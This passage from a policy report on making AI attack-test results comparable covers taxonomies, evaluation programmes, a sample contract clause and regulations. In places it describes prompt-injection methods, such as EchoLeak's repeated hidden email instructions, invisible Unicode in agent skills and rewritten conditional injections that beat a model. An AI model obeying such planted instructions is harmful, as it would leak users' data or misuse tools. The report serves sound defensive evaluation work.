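The layered scheme doesn't record the encoding. Truong-Le and colleagues don't treat attacks that differ only in wording as separate, so the encoded invoice and a plain one could share a record. This suits a catalogue of attacks, but comparing test results would require an extra field for technique.

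The table also shows why properties need precise definitions. McHugh's "concealment" includes plain instructions in white text, so a count of concealed attacks isn't a count of encoded ones. Invisible Unicode characters are even harder to classify. In a demonstrated attack, they carried an instruction inside a "skill", a file that tells an agent how to do a task. Chang and colleagues label the attack hidden but directly understandable, because a person can read the instruction once it is revealed, while Damianakis and Psounis count such characters as obfuscation.

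A layered design is probably best for comparing reports. Testers would first record each attack's properties, then use a written rule to assign its broad category. The rule might count any instruction arriving in content the model reads as indirect injection, whatever its encoding. The totals would add up, and a reader with the records could still pick out the encoded documents.

The list of properties should start short, perhaps with how the attack arrives, its technique, its aim, the number of turns it takes and whether a person could see the instruction. Chang and colleagues add a property only if it captures something the others don't and affects which defences work, which is a sensible way to keep the list short.

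Testers also need permission to leave a fine-grained label blank. For *CTI2TTP* (2026), annotators labelled sentences from cyberattack reports with ATT&CK techniques. They often disagreed when a sentence showed the attacker's tactic, such as stealing data, but not the technique. Some chose the most likely technique and others left the label out. A layered scheme can settle such cases with a rule that testers stop at the most specific level the evidence supports.

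### CVE and CWE

Software security had a similar naming problem in the 1990s, when scanners and databases each used their own names for flaws. In 1999 MITRE launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw a number. If two scanners report the same number, a buyer knows they found the same flaw. Under the programme's rules, flaws that developers can fix independently generally get separate numbers, which settles many borderline cases. When two numbers turn out to refer to the same flaw, the staff mark one as rejected but leave it in the list.

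CVE didn't make counts of flaws comparable. A product may have many CVE numbers because it is badly written or because many people have examined it. CVE numbers also suit flaws in products better than methods of attack. For example, CVE-2025-32711 identifies EchoLeak, an injection that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. According to McHugh, one of its methods was to repeat the instructions under many headings in a long email so that Copilot would retrieve them for questions on different topics. The same method could work on another company's assistant, but that flaw would need its own CVE number.

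CWE gives developers a common name for the same mistake in different products. But analysts often choose entries too broad to be useful, and MITRE now marks some entries as discouraged or prohibited for labelling individual flaws. A scheme for attacks could do the same with entries such as "prompt injection", which are useful for organising a list but give a buyer little information about a test.

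### Virus names and antivirus tests

In 1991 a group of antivirus researchers agreed on a standard form for virus names: the family name followed by the variant. Companies still analysed new viruses separately and often chose different family names. In 2005 MITRE and the US government's computer emergency team tried again with Common Malware Enumeration, which gave each major outbreak a single number. CME-24 was a worm that companies called Nyxem, Blackworm, MyWife and Kama Sutra.

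The numbers reduced confusion over a few large outbreaks, but the scheme couldn't keep up when attackers began producing short-lived variants in huge quantities, and MITRE soon wound it down. Automated tools now produce prompt injections in the same way. Permanent numbers should therefore be assigned to techniques, since a hash is enough to identify an individual prompt.

Common names also didn't make antivirus tests fair. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, which vendors and testers founded in 2008, adopted a testing standard in 2018 that requires testers to publish a plan, notify the vendors and let them comment. Readers can then see how a test worked, but testers still choose the malware and the scoring, so two tests that follow the standard can rank products differently.

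Testers may also distrust rules that vendors help to write. In 2018 the testing company NSS Labs sued the organisation and three vendors, alleging that they had conspired to restrict independent testing. NSS Labs later dropped the case. If model developers controlled an AI testing scheme, testers could make similar complaints.

### MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE has come closer to the kind of comparison a buyer of AI systems needs. Since 2018 it has tested security products by imitating the methods of known hacking groups. Every product in a round faces the same attack, and MITRE publishes what each one detected at each step. It labels the steps using ATT&CK, so a buyer worried about stolen passwords can look at just the steps that involve stealing them.

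MITRE doesn't score or rank the vendors. This avoids an arbitrary choice of weights, but vendors quickly calculated their own totals. One vendor could count every step at which its product recorded anything, and another only the steps at which its product identified the technique, so several could claim to have done best in the same round. The early rounds also didn't measure false alarms, so a product that raised an alert for everything could look excellent. MITRE added a test for them in 2024.

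A similar programme for AI could avoid some of this by publishing one or two standard totals alongside the detailed results. It should also report how often each system completes ordinary tasks.

Experts can disagree about how to apply even ATT&CK's established labels. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two cybersecurity researchers checked whether 147 labels matched ATT&CK's definitions. Their agreement was 0.67 on weighted kappa, which treats near-misses as less serious than larger disagreements. Evaluators using a new scheme for AI attacks are unlikely to agree more than this at first.

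### AppSec Core

*AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) presents a vocabulary for the defensive security work that software engineers do. Its 259 elements cover the conditions that secure software must meet, the practices and tools that achieve them, and the evidence a team should keep. One condition is that a system records enough activity for its owners to detect abuse. A tester can't use these elements to label the attack in the invoice, but the paper is relevant here because Farinha recorded how the vocabulary changed and how often its links to other schemes were wrong.

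Farinha normally considers a change only if at least three independent sources point to the same gap, the content concerns engineering, and no existing element covers it. Of the four proposals that reached a decision, Farinha accepted three and rejected one, a batch of about 35 items that fitted badly but shared no common idea. Every identifier from the first version still exists with its original meaning.

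This is a good model for an attack scheme, but the scheme would also need a written definition of an independent source. Farinha has none, so two lists from MITRE counted as two sources. Three benchmarks that include the same technique may not be independent sources either, because their designers may have copied it from one another.

Farinha also linked the elements to 31 outside sources, using either a process with human review or software that compared the wording. He checked 30 links of each kind and found that 17% of those from the process with human review were wrong, compared with 63% of those from the software. The samples are small and Farinha checked his own work, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large. The links to ATLAS, OWASP's 2025 list and NIST's 2025 taxonomy come from the software, with a later review of the items it couldn't match, so they are a weak basis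 for comparing attack reports.

Farinha also tested an earlier measure, by which the software's links agreed with an outside reference for 100% of 35 items. When Farinha shuffled the pairs at random, the agreement was still 98.2%, so almost any links would have passed. A buyer whose vendor reports 98% agreement for a crosswalk should therefore ask how random matches would have scored.

AppSec Core doesn't work as a crosswalk between attack schemes either, and Farinha doesn't intend it as one. It links an attack to the condition that would prevent it, and the same condition can prevent very different attacks. But it could be useful after a test, when a developer knows which attacks succeeded and needs to decide what to fix.

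### Whether a fixed list helps or hurts

Attackers can invent techniques faster than a committee can approve names for them. A layered scheme can still work if its list of techniques changes often but its broad classes rarely change. Damianakis and Psounis let the list of techniques grow as new attacks appear, but they add a class only if an attack works in a way that no existing class covers, appears in at least three independent sources or incidents, and needs a different kind of defence.

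Evaluators also need a way to classify attacks that don't fit any category yet. They can label the technique "unclassified" and still record how the attack was delivered and what it aimed at. If unclassified attacks make up a growing share of successful attacks, the maintainers need to update the list.

A more serious objection is that developers will train their models against the listed categories and neglect everything else. But evaluators can publish a vocabulary without publishing their test prompts. A developer who makes a model resist unfamiliar encoded instructions has made it safer, even if they did so because the category was listed. The danger is that a model resists the usual examples of each category but not unusual combinations.

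An experiment by Chang and colleagues shows how this could happen. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, resisted all 40 injections in a sample from AgentDojo. The researchers then had another model rewrite the cases so that each injected instruction took effect only under a stated condition, concerned the same topic as the user's task, and changed the content of the agent's work without adding an action. Seven of the 40 new attacks (17.5%) succeeded.

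The contrast probably exaggerates the usual difference, because the researchers had chosen Luna partly for its perfect result on the original cases. The rewriting could also change the user's task. Still, readers could not have detected the weakness from a report of "0% on AgentDojo", while a table of properties would have shown them that these combinations were missing. Evaluators can discourage narrow training by varying the combinations between tests and including some attacks from outside the list.

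### What NIST's proof shows

The last objection is that no finite list can be complete. A proof by Apostol Vassilev, who also led the work on NIST's taxonomy, might seem to confirm this. According to NIST, which announced the proof in June 2026, it shows that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. Guardrails here include the rules, filters and training that stop a system from answering forbidden requests.

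Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that concerns the length of computer programs. The argument goes like this:

1. A policy has infinitely many prompts to block, because an attacker can always add harmless words to a forbidden request.
2. Take the statement "no program of n bits or fewer can output this prompt". There are only finitely many such programs, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
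3. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all the prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and output the prompt.
4. That program needs only about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed amount for its instructions. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. The program would therefore output a prompt that no program of its length can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

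Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The argument needs another step, because it relies on unprovable statements about the length of the shortest program that could produce a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without determining that length. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, so the conclusion can hold only for systems that still answer ordinary requests.

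Experiments support the practical conclusion more strongly. In one, human attackers beat all 12 published defences they faced. Real systems limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but Vassilev notes that nobody has the resources to test them all. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a related limit on checking the programs that AI agents write. Although a checker can eventually confirm every violation of a ban, no finite rulebook can clear every safe program with evidence a machine can check.

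A shared vocabulary is still possible because a finite number of categories can cover infinitely many attacks, just as "odd" and "even" cover infinitely many whole numbers. The labels "typed by the user" and "arrived in content the model read" cover many prompts, including ones nobody has written yet. To use these labels, a tester only has to know how an attack arrived, not whether it would succeed against every possible system.

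The limits are a reason not to certify a system as permanently safe. No list of categories can support such a certificate, because an untried attack in a familiar category may still work. Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Consistent labels would help developers see which kinds of attack each update stopped.

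## Writing comparable tests into contracts and rules

A buyer might write into a contract that an AI agent's "prompt injection success" must stay below 5%. Suppose two suppliers bid to provide an agent that reads a company's email, browses the web and opens its files. Both submit results that satisfy the clause:

| | First supplier | Second supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Typed jailbreaks | Instructions hidden in web pages |
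| System under test | The bare model | The finished agent, with filters on |
| Attempts | 500 prompts, once each | Ten tries at each of 40 goals |
| What counted as success | A judge model found forbidden text | The agent sent out a file |
| Result | 20 of 500 prompts (4%) | 1 of 40 goals (2.5%) |

The tests have no attack in common. The first supplier hasn't tested hidden instructions, although they are the main danger for this agent. The buyer has little basis for objecting, because OWASP counts jailbreaks as prompt injection and the clause doesn't say whose definition applies. The second supplier ran a more relevant test, but 40 goals are too few, because the true rate could still be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence.

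### Rewriting the clause field by field

A clause that requires a test needs to name an attack category and the edition of the taxonomy it comes from, such as NISTAML.015 (indirect prompt injection) in NIST's 2025 taxonomy. This category excludes jailbreaks that users type in themselves. It still covers many techniques and aims, so the tester should also record how each attack reaches the model, its technique, its aim and its number of turns.

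The buyer sets the attack mix before seeing any results, based on how it expects to use the agent. In this example, the attacks arrive in emails for 120 of the 300 goals, in web pages for another 120 and in attachments for 60. A cap of 60 goals for any one technique stops the tester from filling the set with versions of one weak attack. Every bidder faces the same 300 goals, so nobody has to adjust the results for different mixes.

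The tested system should match the one the buyer will use, including its version, instructions, tools, permissions, filters and any fallback model that answers some requests. Otherwise a supplier could test the agent with strict filters and deliver it without them.

The success rule should settle borderline cases in advance. In this clause, an attack succeeds if a file leaves the company's systems, even if the agent sends it to a mistyped address or tells the user afterwards. Opening the file without sending it is a partial result, which the tester reports separately. An agent that refused all work would resist every attack, so the clause also requires the agent to complete ordinary tasks.

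A program can judge most of these attacks. For file theft, the tester plants a unique marker in each file and watches for it to arrive outside the company. Two people then check every success the program reports, plus 100 of the remaining goals picked at random. If they find a success the program missed, they check all the goals. Under the limit below, nine missed successes would turn even a perfect score into a fail, and a sample of 100 would include at least one of the nine about 98% of the time. A clause on typed jailbreaks would need many more human labels.

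The tester makes ten attempts at each goal, using wordings fixed in advance. The tester completes all ten even after one succeeds, so that anyone can later work out the success rate for fewer attempts. A test with an adaptive attacker is also worth buying, but its results belong in a separate report without a pass mark.

The number of goals determines how well the test can support the 5% limit. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the buyer can accept no more than 8 successes in 300 goals. With 100 goals, the most it can accept is one. The choice makes a large difference to good suppliers:

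| True success rate | Chance of passing with 300 goals | Chance of passing with 100 goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99% | 74% |
| 2% | 85% | 40% |
| 4% | 15% | 9% |
| 5% | 3% | 4% |

These figures assume that the goals are independent and the judge makes no mistakes. The shorter test is cheaper, but it would fail 60% of agents with a true rate of 2%, even though that rate is well within the limit.

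A limit on total successes can still allow a high success rate in one category. For example, all eight permitted successes could come from the 60 attachments, a rate of 13%. A buyer who worries most about attachments should test more of them and set a separate limit for them.

Suppliers change their products often, so the contract has to specify which changes require a new test. It also has to prohibit suppliers from training on the attacks. If the tester shares a successful attack so that the supplier can fix the weakness, the tester should replace it with a new one in the next test.

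### The finished clause

The numbers below suit the example, and a buyer would change them to suit its own risks.

1. **Scope.** The Supplier's agent shall resist indirect prompt injection, as defined under NISTAML.015 in NIST AI 100-2 E2025.
2. **Attacks.** An independent Tester, chosen by the Buyer, shall use the same 300 attack goals for every bidder: 120 through emails, 120 through web pages and 60 through attachments. Half shall aim to steal a file and half to misuse a tool. No technique shall account for more than 60 goals.
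3. **System.** The Tester shall test the version, instructions, tools, permissions, filters and fallback models that the Buyer will use.
4. **Attempts.** The Tester shall make ten attempts at each goal, with wordings fixed in advance, and shall not stop at the first success.
5. **Success.** An attempt succeeds if the attacker's instruction causes a file to leave the Buyer's systems or causes a tool to take an action the user did not request. Telling the user does not change the result. An attack reaches its goal if any of the ten attempts succeeds.
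6. **Judge.** A program shall identify successes from the action logs. Two people shall check every goal it marks as reached and 100 others at random. If they find a missed success, they shall check every goal.
7. **Limit.** The agent passes if attacks reach no more than 8 of the 300 goals and the agent completes at least 90 of 100 ordinary tasks.
8. **Records.** The Tester shall give the Buyer one row for each attempt, showing the goal, delivery, technique, aim, number of turns, model that answered, program's verdict and any human verdict. The Tester shall keep the full prompts and logs for three years.
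9. **Secrecy.** The Supplier shall not store, analyse or train on the attacks, except successful ones that the Tester releases for repair. The Tester shall replace released attacks before the next test.
10. **Re-testing.** The Tester shall repeat the test before any change to the items in paragraph 3 reaches the Buyer, and at least every six months. The Supplier may release an urgent security fix first if the Tester completes the test within ten working days.
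11. **Failure.** If the agent fails, the Buyer may disable the affected tools and withhold payment for them until it passes.

The Tester would report the results on one page. This example uses invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tester and test dates | Independent laboratory, 2–13 November 2026 |
| Scheme and edition | NISTAML.015, NIST AI 100-2 E2025 |
| System under test | Agent version 3.2; instructions, tools, permissions and filters in an annex |
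| Models that answered | Main model, 2,910 attempts; fallback model, 90 |
| Attacker | Fixed wordings, no adaptation |
| Attempt budget | Ten per goal, no early stopping |
| Success rule | Paragraph 5 of the contract clause |
| Judge | Log-checking program; 1 false alarm among 8 reported successes, no misses in 100 other goals |
| Goals reached through emails | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |
| Goals reached through web pages | 3 of 120 (2.5%) |
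| Goals reached through attachments | 2 of 60 (3.3%) |
| All goals reached | 7 of 300 (2.3%); the true rate is below 4.3% at 95% confidence |
| Successful single attempts | 19 of 3,000 (0.6%) |
| Partial results | 11 further goals |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 94 of 100 |
| Not tested | Typed jailbreaks, attacks in images, attacks over several turns |
| Records | One row per attempt supplied; Tester holds the prompts, with a hash of the file |

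A second buyer with different priorities could re-weight the three routes, and a researcher could use the rows to map the results onto another scheme.

### What public rules and programmes require

Public rules are much less specific than this clause. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare accuracy metrics in their instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. It lists poisoned data and models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Prompt injection could fall under several of these, but the article doesn't name it.

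The EU AI Act tells the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the Act's legal terms to machine learning research, partly to help the people who will write those methods.

The duties don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that an amending law published on 24 July 2026 extended the deadlines. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

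Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detailed requirements. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had published only one by October 2026, on quality management.

The most important draft for attack testing is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, dated May 2026. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately and has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, events that trigger testing, and acceptance criteria. It has no normative references, so following it wouldn't require a provider to use the categories of NIST, OWASP or MITRE.

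The draft also creates a new problem for crosswalks because its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use. If an attacker plants an instruction in a document that an assistant later retrieves, one evaluator could call the attack data poisoning and another could call it indirect prompt injection, and both could cite the same standard. Public comments closed on 15 July, according to DIN, Germany's standards body, so the text may change.

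The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safety measures to be "sufficiently robust" under pressure such as jailbreaking. It sets no success rate, and each provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

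The code is more demanding about reporting. Providers have to tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. They generally have to update the report for their most capable models every six months. If a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, the provider has to finish the updated report before releasing the change. The code also forbids providers to store or analyse external evaluators' test inputs without permission. Paragraph 9 of the clause above is based on this rule.

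A company buying an email agent would still learn little from the code. It covers models, not finished systems, and focuses on large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the code doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

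The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026. It issued a revised draft on 17 June, after what Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) calls "substantial pushback from industry". The revised clause is about safeguarding government data in language models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists its subjects as data protection, intellectual property and ethical development, and the list includes no attack scheme, measure or threshold. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it.

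The US government's pre-release testing does have a threshold, but it applies to models' advanced cyber capabilities. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 calls for a classified process to measure these capabilities, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains.

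The threshold therefore concerns how well a model can attack other systems. A model far below it could still obey every instruction hidden in an email. The assessments may build on CAISI's voluntary testing of models before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and developers can choose whether to take part.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is more open. NIST (2026) set out the programme in a road map dated 24 July. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data that the developers can't see. NIST plans to publish each model's name, scores and margins of uncertainty. But AITE began with results from only one model and three tests, which cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports that NIST plans to add language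 tasks.

AITE could later be useful for attack testing, because outside organisations can supply private datasets along with a task. For example, a red-teaming firm could offer a secret set of injections. NIST would have to accept the set, and would also need a way to test agents with tools, since prompts sent to a model without tools couldn't show whether an agent would send out a file.

Singapore works mainly through shared tests and international standards. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority partners in the MLCommons jailbreak work, and two of its staff are core authors on the paper by Maple and colleagues. That work provides an attack taxonomy and a measure, the resilience gap, but no pass mark. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that in April Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. ISO's *Artificial intelligence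 — Testing of AI — Part 8* lists it as an approved work item, with a draft from a working group.

A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025), will cover red teaming terminology, attack vectors, methods and reporting. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025, and DIN still lists it at the approved work item stage. A buyer can already cite Part 2 of the series, published in November 2025, but it is a general overview of how to apply software testing standards to AI.

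| Rule or programme | Attack scheme | Measure | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Broad kinds of attack | None for attacks | "Appropriate level" | Applies from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Jailbreaking as an example | Provider chooses | Provider sets its own criteria | Voluntary; in use |
| prEN 18282 | Direct and indirect injection, among others | Clauses on test design | Clause on acceptance criteria | Draft; comments closed July 2026 |
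| GSA clause | Not a main subject | Not a main subject | Not a main subject | Revised proposal, June 2026 |
| June 2026 executive order | None for attacks on models | Classified test of cyber skill | Classified | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| NIST's AITE | None | Scores on image tasks | None | Early phase since July 2026 |
| Singapore and MLCommons | Eight categories of jailbreak | Resilience gap | None | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
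| ISO/IEC 42119-7 and 42119-8 | Part 7 will cover attack vectors | Guidance on methods and reporting | None in the stated scope | In development |

### One test, common reporting or central re-testing

A regulator who wants comparable results could require everyone to take the same test, require everyone to report in the same way, or have one body test every product.

| | One prescribed test | Common reporting rules | Central re-testing |
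|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Each supplier pays for one more test | Low, if suppliers already test | High for the central body, low for buyers |
| Secrecy | Attacks may leak as more testers hold them | Suppliers keep their own prompts | Attacks stay secret, but the body sees confidential products |
| Gaming | Training for the test | Choosing weak attacks | Submitting a specially prepared product |
| Speed of change | Slow if a law names the test | Fast, because the fields rarely change | New attacks are easy to add, but products may queue |
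| Closest supporter | MLCommons | The EU code of practice | NIST, through AITE |

Maple and colleagues argue for a common benchmark with a scope, threat model and method of choosing attacks that evaluators can defend to auditors and regulators. Their argument is convincing for single-message jailbreaks, though MLCommons builds such a benchmark and so has an interest in the conclusion. But the MLCommons test excludes indirect injection, so a regulator who required only that test would learn nothing about the main danger to the email agent.

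Official tests also take a long time to agree on. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, but the first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. Under a temporary shortcut described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the bodies skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well, and leave the comments for the next version. This saves time but somewhat reduces scrutiny. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

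Reporting rules avoid much of the delay. A requirement to report how many attempts the attacker got will still be useful when today's attacks are obsolete. Reporting rules also suit organisations that need different tests. NIST's draft AI 200-2 helps such organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST therefore supports both central and tailored testing, for different purposes.

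A supplier can honestly report an easy test, and random samples only partly address this weakness. If 60% of a supplier's attacks were feeble, five random samples would include at least one feeble attack 99% of the time. But if 2% of attempts succeeded, five samples would include a success only about 10% of the time. Samples are therefore better at exposing a poor test than at showing how the system fails, so the model clause requires a record of every attempt.

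Central re-testing produces the most comparable figures and avoids duplicated work. If ten buyers each tested 40 products, they would run 400 tests, while a central body would run 40. But if every product changed monthly, the body would have to run 480 tests a year. It would need skilled staff as well as money. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that such specialists are hard to recruit.

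Too much secrecy is a risk with a central tester too, since a classified process like the one in the June order gives buyers nothing to compare. AITE's plan to hide the data but publish the scores is better. The tester should also sometimes buy access as an ordinary customer, in case suppliers submit a safer version than the one they sell.

Common reporting is probably the best starting point for most products, because it costs little and can cover new kinds of attack. It won't make different tests comparable by itself, so a neutral body should also run an anchor set and re-test a random sample of products. Testing every version centrally makes sense for the few systems where a successful attack could do the most damage. If the re-tests regularly showed much higher attack success rates than suppliers had reported, the case for testing all products centrally would be much stronger.
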